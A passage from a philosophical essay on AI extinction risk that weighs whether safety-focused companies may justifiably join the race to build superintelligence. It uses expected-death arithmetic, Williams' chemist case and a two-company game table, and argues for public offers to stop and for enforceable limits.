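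One commenter replies that lawful force doesn't always belong to the state, since Parliament was defending the law when it fought Charles I. That may be true where a government leaves people no peaceful way to resist it, but people who fear AI can still vote, protest, resign and campaign for a treaty. PauseAI adds that keeping these options open makes it less likely that frightened people will act alone.

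### Building it because others would

Developers are the other group that appeals to extinction. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him. Anthropic gives a fuller version of this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models, where it describes its work as "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less about safety.

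Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. A laboratory offers George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic about the work. Williams thought something was wrong with utilitarianism because it made the answer obvious.

Suppose that if the careful company stays out of the race, its rivals will build a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the company joins and wins, the risk is 10%. On a strict count, its own system then carries 800 million expected deaths, which weigh as much as 40 billion if *m* is 50, while it prevents only 1.6 billion. The company is therefore not permitted to build the system, just as Nozick's A may not kill B to stop W from killing three other people.

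But B would have lived if A had done nothing, whereas the people at risk from the careful company would have faced twice the risk from its rivals. It seems fairer to count only the risk the company adds to what people would have faced anyway. On this measure it adds none, and the gamble looks much easier to justify. The lesser-evil argument relies on this way of counting, so it depends on the company being right about what would happen without it.

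#### What difference the company makes

A new company might make a difference even though, as Yudkowsky agrees, AI research would continue if any one developer stopped. It might bring superintelligence forward by a year that safety researchers badly needed, by attracting investment and talent and frightening its rivals into moving faster. It might also join the less careful companies at the frontier without replacing any of them.

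If rivals would build the same system anyway, the company can't claim the full benefits either, because the rivals' system would presumably cure diseases too. A developer that counts only the extra risk from its own participation must also count only the extra benefit, which may be little more than getting the cures slightly sooner.

#### How sure a company has to be

The company might also be wrong about whether it is helping. Suppose joining the race will either lower the risk of extinction or raise it by the same amount. If *m* is 50, the possible harm counts fifty times as much as the possible good, so the company has to be at least 98% sure it is helping. Even if *m* is 10, it has to be 91% sure.

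It is hard to see how anyone could be so confident about the effects of joining a race. Founders also stand to gain a great deal of money and fame from believing that the world needs their company. Yudkowsky thinks the industry selects founders who don't see the difficulties, which seems uncharitable as a claim about all of them. But even an honest founder knows more about her own company's precautions than about her rivals', and will tend to think her company is the most careful.

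#### When every company reasons alike

Suppose that two companies each regard themselves as the careful one, and that each estimates the risk of extinction as follows:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 2% | 25% |
| We build | 10% | 20% |

If the rival is going to build, building too lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. Both companies therefore build and expect a 20% risk, when it could have been 2%. Each can sincerely say that its decision made the world safer, but that decision also gives the other company more reason to believe that someone will build superintelligence anyway.

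A company with these beliefs should want to stop if its rival does, so it can seek an agreement to stop, which is a milder option than building. Until it gets one, the lesser-evil argument might permit it to keep building, but only if it publicly offers to stop when others do, supports enforceable limits on everyone, and pushes the technology no further than it needs to. A company that lobbied against such limits would have little basis for claiming that its rivals forced it to build.

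The objection to acting on private forecasts also applies to developers. They don't intend to hurt anyone, which makes them very different from someone who throws a firebomb. But a company that builds superintelligence to keep it from worse rivals is still acting on its own estimate of the danger, and the people it puts at risk can't avoid that danger by obeying any rule. The company could answer that its government allows it to build, whereas no government allows arson. That difference is real, but a government can't waive the rights of people in other countries.
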